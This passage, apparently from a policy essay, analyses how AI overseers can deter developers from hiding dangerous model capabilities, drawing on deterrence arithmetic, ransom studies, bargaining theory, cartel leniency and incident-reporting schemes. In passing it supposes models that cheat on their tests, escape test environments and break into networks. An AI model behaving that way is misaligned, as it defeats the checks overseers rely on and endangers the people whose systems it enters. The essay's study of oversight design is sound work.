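Suppose hiding a capability is worth $2 billion to the developer, the chance of discovery is 0.4 and the penalty is $8 billion. The expected penalty is then $3.2 billion, so hiding does not pay. If everyone knows that discovery leads to a $3 billion settlement, the expected penalty falls to $1.2 billion, and hiding pays. The harm comes entirely from the reduced penalty. If an overseer spent a year in talks but still collected the full $8 billion, and the delay was worth nothing to the developer, the expected penalty would still be $3.2 billion.

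A small discount does no harm in this example either. The expected penalty stays above $2 billion as long as the settlement is above $5 billion, so the overseer could give up more than a third of the fine without making concealment worthwhile. An occasional generous settlement is also tolerable. If the overseer settles some cases for $3 billion and takes the rest to court for the full $8 billion, concealment becomes worthwhile only if developers expect more than 60% of discovered cases to end in a settlement. The overseer's reputation therefore matters more than any one deal, though with so few frontier developers, a single deal may determine that reputation.

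The fines legislators have set are much smaller than $8 billion. The table applies the same gain and chance of discovery to California's maximum fine for one violation and the EU's maximum for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion.

| Penalty if discovered | Amount ($ billion) | Expected penalty ($ billion) | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty in the example | 8 | 3.2 | No |
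| Known settlement | 3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | 1.2 | 0.48 | Yes |
| SB 53 maximum, one violation | 0.001 | 0.0004 | Yes |

Under both laws, a developer profits from concealment whether or not anyone negotiates with it. The EU fine would be smaller than the gain even if discovery were certain. Even if a California court treated each day of a year's silence as a separate violation, the fines would total $365 million, less than a fifth of the gain. An overseer that waives a fine of this size therefore gives up almost no deterrence.

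Talks could still weaken deterrence in the EU when the secret is worth less. With a 0.4 chance of discovery, the maximum fine deters a developer that stands to gain less than $480 million from concealment. If the Commission were known to halve its fines in negotiation, it would deter only developers that stood to gain less than $240 million.

Discovery also costs a developer more than the statutory fine. Customers may leave, private plaintiffs may sue, and the Commission may restrict the model. For a large developer, these losses probably make up most of F. An overseer that settles its own case can't waive them, just as Australia could not stop California from including the Medicare breach in its lawsuit.

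California has also asked a court to make OpenAI give up profits. That could involve far more money than SB 53 fines, but to deter concealment, the overseer has to take more than the gain, because it won't discover every case. In the example, a developer that loses its $2 billion whenever the overseer catches it still keeps the money 60% of the time, so hiding is worth $1.2 billion on average.

All of these figures except the legal ceilings are invented, and p is the hardest to replace with a real one. Overseers learn only of the concealments that come to light, so nobody knows what share of the total those are. The calculation also applies only to a developer that knows what its model can do and decides to hide it. Nobody has proven that a developer did this in any of the 2026 disputes over late disclosure. The prospect of a lenient settlement could not have tempted a developer to hide a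 capability it did not know about, although it may have made the developer less careful about looking for one.

### Do ransoms lead to more kidnappings?

Governments have argued for half a century about whether concessions to kidnappers invite more kidnapping. The evidence on this question is thin, but better than the evidence for AI. Jenkins (2018) reviews it in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the research organisation RAND. He describes in detail the main study on the objectors' side, by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016).

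Brandt, George and Sandler compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they never pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, among them France, Germany and Italy. They fitted a Bayesian Poisson change-point model to terrorist kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. The model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as a random count around an underlying rate. They used it to estimate when that rate shifted and how much the kidnappers' earlier success in winning concessions affected it.

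These successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the whole period. The three researchers also estimated that by refusing to pay, the United States and Britain had avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens. In *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) had already found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than either deaths or violent endings in earlier incidents.

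These are large effects, but the countries' actual behaviour differed less than their stated policies. According to Jenkins's account of the figures, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases after 2001, compared with 23.8% of cases involving the ten paying countries. When the US government refuses to pay, an employer, a relative or another government may do so. An academic review of 20 countries also found that what governments say about ransoms often differs from what they do in private, according to its co-author's summary in the newsletter Insight Threat Intel. Geography may also explain part of the result. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda took some of its hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to seize than Americans.

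New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, however, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It reports that militants and pirates had taken 225 Americans since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Jenkins also finds no clear link, using a separate database and RAND's research in the 1970s.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether paying a ransom makes the payer's own citizens more attractive targets, and the other is whether it increases kidnapping overall. Counts by nationality can answer the first question, though they don't account for how many citizens of each country were within reach. They would miss an overall increase if ransoms paid for more kidnappers who seized whichever foreigner they could reach. The second question is the relevant one for an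 AI overseer. All the developers it oversees can see what it does, so it needs to know whether a concession increases the total amount of concealment. On that question the statistical evidence favours the objectors, with the reservations above.

Jenkins's own cases support this. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. The following year it released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina the government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas turned to companies, which paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Uruguay the government also refused, but the kidnappings continued, in many cases because the guerrillas wanted publicity. Jenkins concludes, though he admits his case is shaky, that there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters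 it. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing them doesn't deter it, because kidnappers may still get publicity without a ransom.

The most useful comparison in his paper is with ordinary crime in the United States, where families routinely paid ransoms, often with the FBI's help, yet kidnapping for ransom stayed uncommon. Jenkins attributes this to the high probability that kidnappers would be caught and severely punished. In terms of the calculation, the ransom raised G, but p × F was still larger. The families negotiated for the hostage's release without promising anything about prosecution. An overseer can likewise negotiate to contain a dangerous model and leave the penalty to a prosecutor.

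### How far a developer resembles a kidnapper

The chance to negotiate is probably a minor motive for most concealment. Unlike a kidnapper, who takes a hostage in order to make a demand, a developer that hides test results usually hopes never to have to talk about them. It gains bargaining power only if the overseer discovers the concealment, and then only because it has the records and controls the model. The larger motive is to keep the sales, or the lead over competitors, that the developer would have lost by disclosing.

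It is also easier to punish a company after talks than a kidnapper. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the database that Jenkins uses. A frontier developer has offices, bank accounts and thousands of employees, so it can't collect its concession and vanish. An overseer can negotiate with it and still fine it months later.

Other differences make concessions to a developer more dangerous. Jenkins suggests that the American policy may have failed to deter some kidnappers because they hadn't heard of it, didn't believe it or wanted something other than money. A developer's lawyers will read a published settlement closely, and most companies are motivated largely by profit. If rewards encourage further kidnappings by scattered militants who may misunderstand the policy, they could encourage further concealment more strongly among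 a few well-advised companies.

Refusing to negotiate has drawbacks too. Jenkins cites a West Point study which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but 12% of those from other Western countries. The groups' hatred of the United States probably explains some of that gap. Still, a government that refuses on principle may be protecting future victims while leaving current ones in more danger. An AI overseer would face the same trade-off if only the developer could say which laboratories or power companies a model had already broken into.

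### What bargaining theory adds

A hidden nuclear programme is still running when a rival discovers it, and a dangerous model may be too. The deterrence calculation leaves this out because it treats the offence as finished once it is discovered. The overseer still needs the violator to do something, such as shut the programme down, and a penalty for past conduct may not achieve that. *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) presents a mathematical theory of when two states can make a deal to end a nuclear programme.

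A deal is possible only if the overseer and the violator would otherwise have a damaging conflict. By avoiding it, they prevent losses and can divide the benefit between them. If the overseer would do nothing anyway, there is no benefit to divide, and the violator has no reason to give anything up.

This result counts against using talks as a substitute for penalties, because a low penalty weakens negotiation as well as deterrence. A developer that faces at most a $1 million fine loses little if talks fail, so it has little reason to accept a costly restriction on a profitable model. It may attend meetings and even apologise, as OpenAI did in Australia, but it would normally take a credible threat to make it withdraw a product against its interests.

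Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. An earlier model of theirs may help explain why. In it, one state watches another's programme through imperfect intelligence and, if there is no deal, waits until a weapon seems imminent before attacking. The other state therefore has no immediate conflict to fear during the middle years.

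The late deal, not the early one, supports the moral-hazard objection. A state that refuses it faces immediate attack, a more severe threat than the sanctions behind an early deal. Yet the late deal must also be more generous, presumably because a state on the verge of a weapon has more to give up. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and carry on with its programme.

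When a model first shows some skill at breaking into networks, its developer could disclose this and accept monitoring. But the developer may prefer to wait if it expects better terms once the model is far more capable and thousands of businesses depend on it. The overseer that grants those terms will see the benefit in the case before it, but not the other developers that have decided to postpone their own disclosures.

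Bargaining theory gives supporters of talks only a partial answer to the objection that talks reward concealment. Once an overseer has discovered a concealed capability, a deal may be its best remaining option, and refusing one won't undo the concealment. But before the discovery, the overseer would have wanted every developer to believe that it would never make such a deal.

How closely this applies to AI depends on the overseer's legal powers. States have to bargain because no court can reliably order them to disarm. The European Commission has less need to offer generous terms, because it can fine a provider that refuses to withdraw a model. SB 53 gives California no such power, so its position is closer to that of the watching state.

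### An offer open to everyone

A benefit has the opposite effect on deterrence if an overseer offers it to all developers in advance. Suppose that any developer that discloses a dangerous capability on time receives something worth B, such as priority for government contracts. A developer that hides the capability forfeits B, so hiding now pays only if

G > p × F + B

If instead the overseer gives a concession worth C to a developer it has caught, the concession comes off the penalty, and hiding pays if

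G > p × (F − C)

In the original example, with a penalty of $8 billion, a standing offer worth $1 billion raises the threshold for hiding from $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion. A $1 billion concession after discovery instead lowers it from $3.2 billion to $2.8 billion. The benefit is the same size in both cases, but only developers that disclosed receive the standing offer.

The offer has to exclude developers that have already been caught. If a developer could still claim the benefit, B, after discovery, it would forfeit B only when its concealment succeeded. With a 0.4 chance of discovery, the offer would lose 40% of its effect. Rules that reduce penalties for violators that report themselves before discovery rest on similar reasoning, though they apply to developers that have already done something wrong.

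Standing offers are expensive because the overseer has to honour them for every developer that discloses, including those that would have disclosed without one. Under California's fines, the benefit in this example would have to be worth almost the full $2 billion the developer gains by hiding. No state is likely to pay that in cash. It might offer something worth more to the developer than what the state gives up, such as quick approval for a data centre, but only if the approval would have been safe to give anyway.

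Easier enforcement partly offsets this drawback. Coe et al. argue that the superpowers could coerce a few states into obeying the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons only because most of the others complied voluntarily under a "grand bargain". Coercing many states would have taken too many resources. The same should hold for a small regulator. California has one AI Science Advisor to review developers' summaries of internal risk, and one person can investigate a single evasive company much more thoroughly than they could investigate five.

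### Are recognition and delay rewards in themselves?

Some scholars think that talks reward a violator even when it wins no lower penalty or other concession. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, argues that formal negotiations give a rebel group recognition and bring it closer to winning concessions. She gathered monthly records on 106 rebel groups in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, and found that 36 of them had explicitly demanded talks. Each additional terrorist attack in a month raised the odds of negotiations the next month by about 16%. The predicted chance of talks rose from about 30% with no attacks to about 88% with roughly 20.

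Her data show that talks followed violence, but not that talks then caused more violence, as the moral-hazard objection claims. Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, tested that claim directly with 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges from 1978 to 2005. Authorities negotiated in about a third of the cases, and the terrorists won at least part of their demands in about half of those. A 1% rise in the rate of negotiation was associated with a 0.72% rise in a logarithmic index of terrorism that combines incidents, deaths and hostages. For successful negotiations alone, the figure was 0.37%. The economists conclude that failed talks are even worse than successful ones.

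That conclusion doesn't follow from those figures. In their regressions, a rise of one percentage point has almost the same estimated effect on the index whichever rate is used (the coefficients are 0.98 for all negotiations and 1.04 for successful ones). The percentage figure is smaller for successful negotiations because they were half as common, so a 1% rise in their rate is fewer percentage points. Arin and colleagues provide better evidence by putting both rates into one regression, where the rate of success no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that willingness to negotiate matters more than what the terrorists win, although the two rates overlap so heavily that a regression can't separate them well. The results also conflict between countries, since terrorism rose in Iraq and Lebanon after an unexpected increase in negotiation but fell in Colombia.

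Recognition is probably worth much less to a frontier developer than to a rebel group. OpenAI's chief executive was already meeting Australia's deputy prime minister before the government knew about the Medicare breach. Public talks about a concealed danger are more likely to embarrass such a company than to flatter it. A small developer that ministers had never heard of might value the attention more. An overseer can avoid the problem by meeting every developer regularly, so that a violator gets no more access than an honest competitor.

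A developer may instead value the chance to avoid being known as a violator. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states caught pursuing nuclear weapons are more likely to comply if they can deny that they ever broke the rules. Much nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, which makes the denial possible. If companies behave similarly, an overseer could contain a danger sooner by letting the developer describe its concealment as a misunderstanding. But that description could help the developer in private lawsuits, and other companies would see no sign that anyone had been punished for hiding something.

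The effect of delay is easier to calculate. Suppose the $2 billion gain in the original example comes from a year of sales, or about $167 million a month, and the developer keeps selling at that rate during talks. After 18 months it has earned another $3 billion. This cuts the net penalty from $8 billion to $5 billion, the point at which hiding the capability becomes profitable even though the overseer has conceded nothing. Paying a fine later is also cheaper than paying it now, so at an interest rate of 8% hiding becomes profitable after about 14 months. If the penalty were the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion, a little over seven months of sales would cover all of it.

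A lawsuit takes time too, and the developer can usually keep selling while it runs. The delay from talks rewards the developer for talking only if the overseer would otherwise have stopped the sales sooner. The Commission might be able to do that by restricting the model. An attorney general who would have to wait years for a judgment might lose no time by talking, as long as the talks don't delay filing the lawsuit.

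## Do lower penalties for coming forward bring out hidden violations?

An overseer can offer a lower penalty without negotiating. Under a leniency rule, it announces in advance how much it will reduce the penalty for violators that report themselves before anyone finds out. This gives a developer that has already hidden something a reason to confess, whereas a settlement after discovery makes hiding more attractive by reducing the penalty for getting caught. If the reduction for confessing is too large, though, a developer can hide a capability, profit from it for a while and then confess with little penalty.

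### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. They started from Becker's comparison of the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. In their simplest case, an authority examines people at random with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a penalty, F. A person who confesses always pays a smaller amount, r, and the authority doesn't examine them.

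An offender will confess if r is no higher than p × F. If the authority sets r at or slightly below that level, offenders still face about the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence is essentially unchanged, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess.

The developer in the earlier example gains $2 billion by hiding a capability, with a 0.4 chance of discovery and an $8 billion penalty. If it stays silent, its expected penalty is $3.2 billion, so the penalty for reporting itself should be just under that amount. Even with this discount of about $4.8 billion, a developer that hides the capability and then confesses loses more than it gained. The overseer also learns of a danger that it would otherwise have had a 60% chance of missing.

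Now suppose a whistleblower comes forward and the chance of discovery rises to 0.9. The developer would then pay up to $7.2 billion to settle, and the discount should shrink to match.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty for reporting itself ($ billion) | Discount from the full penalty ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Just under 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | Just under 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | Just under 7.2 | 0.8 |

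Kaplow and Shavell give the same advice for ordinary crime. The penalty reduction should be large if a person confesses when the police have little evidence, and small if the police have already built a case.

A discount that never shrinks would weaken deterrence. Suppose a whistleblower appears in four cases out of nine, and nine-tenths of those cases end in discovery, so the overall chance of discovery is still 0.4. If the developer could always confess for $3.2 billion, it would wait to see whether a whistleblower appeared. It would then pay in only four cases out of nine, for an expected penalty of about $1.4 billion, and hiding would be profitable. If the penalty for confessing rises to $7.2 billion once a whistleblower appears, the expected penalty returns to $3.2 billion.

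In practice the overseer can't see p, and the developer usually hears of an internal complaint before the overseer does. Leniency rules therefore tend to rely on events that both sides can date, such as the opening of an investigation.

### Which developers would stay silent

Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some offenders don't confess even when confessing would lower their penalty. Some don't know that they have broken a rule, like a developer that hasn't noticed its model cheated on its tests. Some underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught. Others know from their circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught, and they are the hardest to persuade.

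A developer that uses a dangerous model only in-house might put the chance of discovery at 0.1. Its expected penalty for staying silent is then $0.8 billion, so it won't confess if the penalty for confessing is $3.2 billion. If the overseer lowered that penalty to $0.8 billion to reach this developer, any other developer could hide a capability worth $2 billion, confess later and keep $1.2 billion. Leniency therefore works best on violators that already fear discovery, and a penalty for confessing that is high enough to deter concealment will fail to bring out many of the best-hidden violations.

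A developer might also confess to something small in order to hide something large. In Kaplow and Shavell's fuller theory, which allows for violations of different seriousness, the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, and somewhat less often those who admit a minor violation. It can skip examining only those who admit the most serious violation, and anyone it catches lying should pay the maximum penalty. An AI overseer that receives a report of one harmless escape from a test environment should therefore keep asking about others.

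A larger difficulty is that the overseer controls only part of the penalty. Suppose $1.2 billion of the $8 billion is an EU fine and the other $6.8 billion is lost customers and private lawsuits. If the confession becomes public, the developer is certain to lose the $6.8 billion. Even if the European Commission waived its whole fine, confessing would save the developer money on average only if the chance of discovery were above 85%. Customers might forgive a developer that came forward, which would lower that threshold. Still, on these numbers the developer would value confidentiality far more than a discount on the fine. In California, SB 53's fines are so small that reducing them would make little difference.

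Confidentiality is harder to justify when other people are in danger. If a model has broken into a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know. The overseer could warn the hospital without publishing the developer's name, but the hospital may well then sue or talk to the press.

### What leniency did to cartels

Antitrust authorities have the longest experience with leniency. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised lenient treatment to the first cartel member that confesses, even if an investigation has already begun. The department says a leniency programme needs severe sanctions, a strong fear of detection, and transparent and predictable enforcement. American state laws on frontier AI so far lack severe sanctions.

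The number of confessions is a poor measure of success, because a programme that deterred every cartel would receive none and one that encouraged cartels might receive many. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead predicted how the number of discovered cartels would change over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller tested these predictions on every US indictment and information report (another kind of charging document) over 20 years. The results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

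This evidence is good but indirect, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. A later fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had become more careful. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the EU's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder, although his data ended in 2003, soon after a major revision of the programme.

Leniency seems to have helped authorities finish cases more often than it alerted them to new ones, which is less encouraging for an overseer that hopes to hear about unknown dangers. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimate that 80% to 90% of leniency applications reached the Justice Department after it had launched an investigation. In the EU, more than half of the first applicants came forward after officials had raided the companies, and nearly 40% did so at least a year after the cartel had ended. Late confessions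 are still useful, because they can supply evidence that would otherwise take years to gather.

Leniency can also backfire. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang derive plausible conditions under which a leniency programme results in more cartels. This could happen, for example, if prosecutors become so busy with confessed cases that they stop looking for others. A state with a single AI Science Advisor would quickly have this problem if every developer began reporting minor incidents in return for protection.

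### Polluters and companies that disclose crimes

Environmental regulation resembles AI more closely in one respect, because a factory that breaks its permit usually has no partner in the offence. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The agency can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules, so it shouldn't profit from hiding a violation and then confessing.

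*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Enforcement and leniency both seem to have mattered. However, regulators don't choose their targets at random, and a facility with more violations may be more likely both to attract inspectors and to have something to disclose. Even so, the result should worry any overseer that plans to offer leniency in place of inspections.

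In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Short and Toffel found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these facilities, and Short and Toffel judge that this was warranted. But the facilities chose to come forward, so well-run plants may be overrepresented. An AI overseer would take a bigger risk by relaxing its scrutiny after one honest report, since the developer could have confessed to a minor incident in order to be watched less closely.

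The Justice Department also offers leniency for corporate crime outside antitrust. Under the May 2025 version of its Criminal Division's policy, a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully and corrected the problem would not be prosecuted if there were no aggravating circumstances, though it still had to give up its profits from the offence. The disclosure had to come before a government investigation or an imminent threat of exposure. A company that reported in good faith but narrowly failed to qualify could get 75% off the bottom of the sentencing range for fines, while one that waited and then cooperated could get at most 50%.

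Even a 50% reduction is generous to a company that waited. In the running example, it would cut the fine from $8 billion to $4 billion and the expected fine to $1.6 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain from hiding. If prosecutors also took the $2 billion gain, a company that got caught would lose $6 billion. The expected loss would be $2.4 billion, making hiding slightly unprofitable again.

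The policy would apply to an AI developer only if the concealment involved a federal crime, such as defrauding investors or lying to a federal agency. Breaching SB 53 alone would not be enough.

### A lone developer has nobody to race

A cartel member may confess because it thinks the authorities are close to catching it, or because it thinks another member will confess first and get the best deal. The second fear can prompt a confession even when the authorities know nothing. It doesn't apply to a developer that hides its own test results, because the developer has no partner who could confess first.

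Without a rival, the main argument for leniency once an investigation has begun also disappears. Antitrust authorities can justify a large discount at that stage because the confessor brings evidence against the other cartel members. A lone developer's confession mostly provides evidence against the developer itself, so although it may still help contain the danger, the overseer has less reason to reward it with a large discount. An AI overseer should therefore shrink its discount as discovery nears, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, rather than copy the American cartel programme.

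A developer that conceals a capability on its own has no rival firm that might confess first, and its employees are the closest substitute. Since 1994, the Justice Department has had a separate antitrust leniency policy for individuals who come forward when their employers do not, so a company has to worry that anyone who took part might report it. An OECD paper on American cartel enforcement also discusses policies that encourage whistleblowers and complainants in order to make cartels less stable.

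Angelucci and Han note that leniency schemes for employees are rare, and that schemes for companies often protect the employees involved as well. This protection may make it easier for managers to support a confession, but it gives employees who expect their company to report less reason to go first. A government could restore that incentive by protecting only employees who report before the company does.

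SB 53 fines the developer, so immunity from those fines would give its employees little reason to come forward. They are more likely to worry about losing their jobs or valuable shares. Protection from retaliation helps them keep their jobs, and a payment might compensate them for lost shares. An overseer that pays for reports will have to separate real warnings from grudges and speculation, which again requires people who understand the models.

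Agisilaou (2013), a doctoral thesis on cartels, shows that a leniency programme may deter too little if it ignores what companies spend on avoiding detection. An AI developer could avoid detection without spending much, by restricting test results to a few trusted employees or by not running the most revealing tests. If employees can earn money by reporting, managers have more reason to withhold the results from them. Overseers may therefore need rules on which tests a developer must run and which staff must see the results.

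Outside testers could also raise the chance of discovery. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "targeted safe harbors" that protect auditors and safety researchers acting in good faith. Without that protection, a company might sue an auditor over a damaging report or suspend the account of a researcher who found a way around its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues would protect testers only if they followed disclosed rules of engagement and responsible disclosure practices, and did not steal or misuse sensitive information. A court or other body could decide afterward whether a tester had met these conditions. Developers could adopt much of this by contract, without legislation.

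These safe harbours would not protect a developer that reports its own concealment. They would make confessing more attractive by raising p, without reducing the penalty. Their reach is limited, however, because most outside researchers see only the public version of a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access, but they acknowledge that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible. For now, an overseer is more likely to learn of a hidden internal model from an employee.

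### Safe harbours for the developers themselves

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose safe harbours from liability for developers that report, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Governments would receive reports with the developer's name attached, while other developers and independent experts might receive versions without it. Leaving out the name would address part of the $6.8 billion problem, although the details of an incident may make the developer easy to identify.

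Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". A legislature could read that narrowly, so that nobody could use the report as evidence, or broadly, so that the developer could not be punished for the incident it described. With a broad safe harbour and no deadline, a developer could hide a capability for a year and then report it without penalty when an employee threatened to leave with the evidence.

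Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers that join voluntarily pay a bond upfront, which they would get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. With a 0.4 chance of discovery, a $1 billion bond would add $400 million to the expected cost of hiding something, which is 400 times the $1 million maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The overseer also wouldn't have to collect a penalty. But a developer planning to conceal something may not sign up.

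Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, question whether one reporting system can serve both learning and punishment. They reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems have both aims, because fines discourage the voluntary reports everyone could learn from.

People most often recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes identifying details and has no power to punish airlines. With certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports in enforcement. When the railways' regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

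Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines. Competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run another of aviation's reporting programmes. The aviation system also depends heavily on reports from individuals such as pilots, so it is a better precedent for a confidential channel for employees to report concerns than for corporate leniency.

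Wei and Heim find more support for compulsory reporting of serious incidents. They cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The threat of a penalty can therefore help, provided the duty to report is clear.

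Wei and Heim report a consensus that companies should be able to report their own near misses, incidents that could have caused harm but didn't, without punishment. Many of the AI incidents that current statutes leave out are near misses, such as a model escaping a test without hurting anyone. A government could require reports of serious incidents, with fines for failing to report, and let a separate body collect reports of near misses in confidence. But a developer that knowingly hid a near miss for a year shouldn't qualify for the same protection as one that reported it within days.

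### Where Australia would draw the line

Australia's planned 2027 bill would set a compulsory deadline for reporting incidents and combine fines with some protection for developers that meet it. The government has not yet said how long developers will have or how much protection they will get.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows how the deadline could discourage companies that miss it from reporting at all. The company wrote to Services Australia at least 29 days after recording the breach, so it would have missed a 72-hour limit like New York's by almost four weeks. If only timely reporters received protection, OpenAI would have faced the full penalty from the fourth day, whether it confessed or got caught. It would have had a strong reason to say nothing, since the agency might never have found the breach on its own.

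Parliament could avoid this by adding a smaller discount for developers that report late but before anyone else has found out. A developer that met the deadline would pay no reporting penalty. One that missed it but came forward unprompted would pay slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. One that was found out first would get no leniency. The penalty could rise slightly with each day of delay, so that a developer that had already missed the deadline would still gain by reporting today instead of next week.

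The protection would also have to cover the separate criminal offence that Australian officials are studying, or a developer could report on time and still face a more serious charge. And an Australian promise would not bind other governments, as California showed when it used the Medicare breach in its lawsuit.

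## How do sanctions, dialogue and a mix of the two compare?

A leniency rule has little effect on a developer that expects to get away with hiding something. If the overseer finds out anyway, it has to punish the developer, talk to it, or do both. Scholars of arms control and business regulation have argued over this choice for decades, largely because they disagree about why anyone breaks a rule. A penalty does little to help a violator comply if it misunderstood the rule or lacked the means to follow it, while talks might help. But if the violator cheated because it benefited from doing so, talks without the threat of a penalty give it no reason to stop.

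### Confusion or calculation

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case for dialogue in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the treaty's wording is unclear, the government lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes time.

Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report how much they used. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help, so fining them would not have produced the figures. In a later book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the Chayeses used this diagnosis to propose a strategy of clarifying rules, helping parties that struggle to comply and making everyone's conduct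 more visible, with little reliance on sanctions.

Some of the 2026 disputes over AI fit their account. For example, unclear wording caused the doubt over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Lack of means is a weaker excuse for OpenAI, which was spending over $500,000 a day to search its old records and could afford to notify a victim by email. A small developer that trains one very large model might have a better claim to need help.

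Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They argue that governments choose treaties that commit them to little more than they would have done anyway. The SALT II arms treaty, for instance, left the superpowers room to increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. The paper illustrates the argument with a school board member who hears few mistakes from two districts' orchestras, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that cut them may have switched to easier music.

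Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They modelled two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and could agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so deterring it takes a longer punishment. The threat of two periods without cooperation after every violation could sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent breakdown could sustain a cut of only about 37%.

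The new AI laws are fairly shallow in this sense. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them, so full compliance with that law would be little evidence of whether the same companies would obey an order to withdraw a profitable model. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia they would welcome a duty to report, but that doesn't prove much either.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s offers some support for Downs and colleagues. It was a deep commitment that limited the size of warships, and Japan broke it "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely", in the words of a historian they quote. The cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

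The example of oil tankers is more useful to an AI overseer because the rules changed partway through. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limit many times over. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without a certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

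Supporters of dialogue credit the easier inspections, while Downs and colleagues credit the detentions. Both began at the same time, so the case can't separate their effects, but it does suggest that overseers should write rules they can check. A duty to report what a model can do is hard to check, like the old limit on discharges, because only the developer sees whether it has complied. Overseers could more easily check whether a developer has admitted an outside auditor, just as inspectors could check whether a ship had the required ballast tank.

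Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more to improve compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Cheaper and better safety methods might do the same for AI developers' compliance, but an overseer can't produce them on demand when it catches a violator.

### Which explanation fits deliberate concealment?

Downs and colleagues have the better explanation of deliberate concealment. A developer that knows its model gives expert help with a pathogen, but tells its overseer that the tests found nothing, has decided that lying is worth it. It is not confused or unable to comply. Unclear law may explain why a developer didn't volunteer a fact, but it can't explain a false answer to a direct question.

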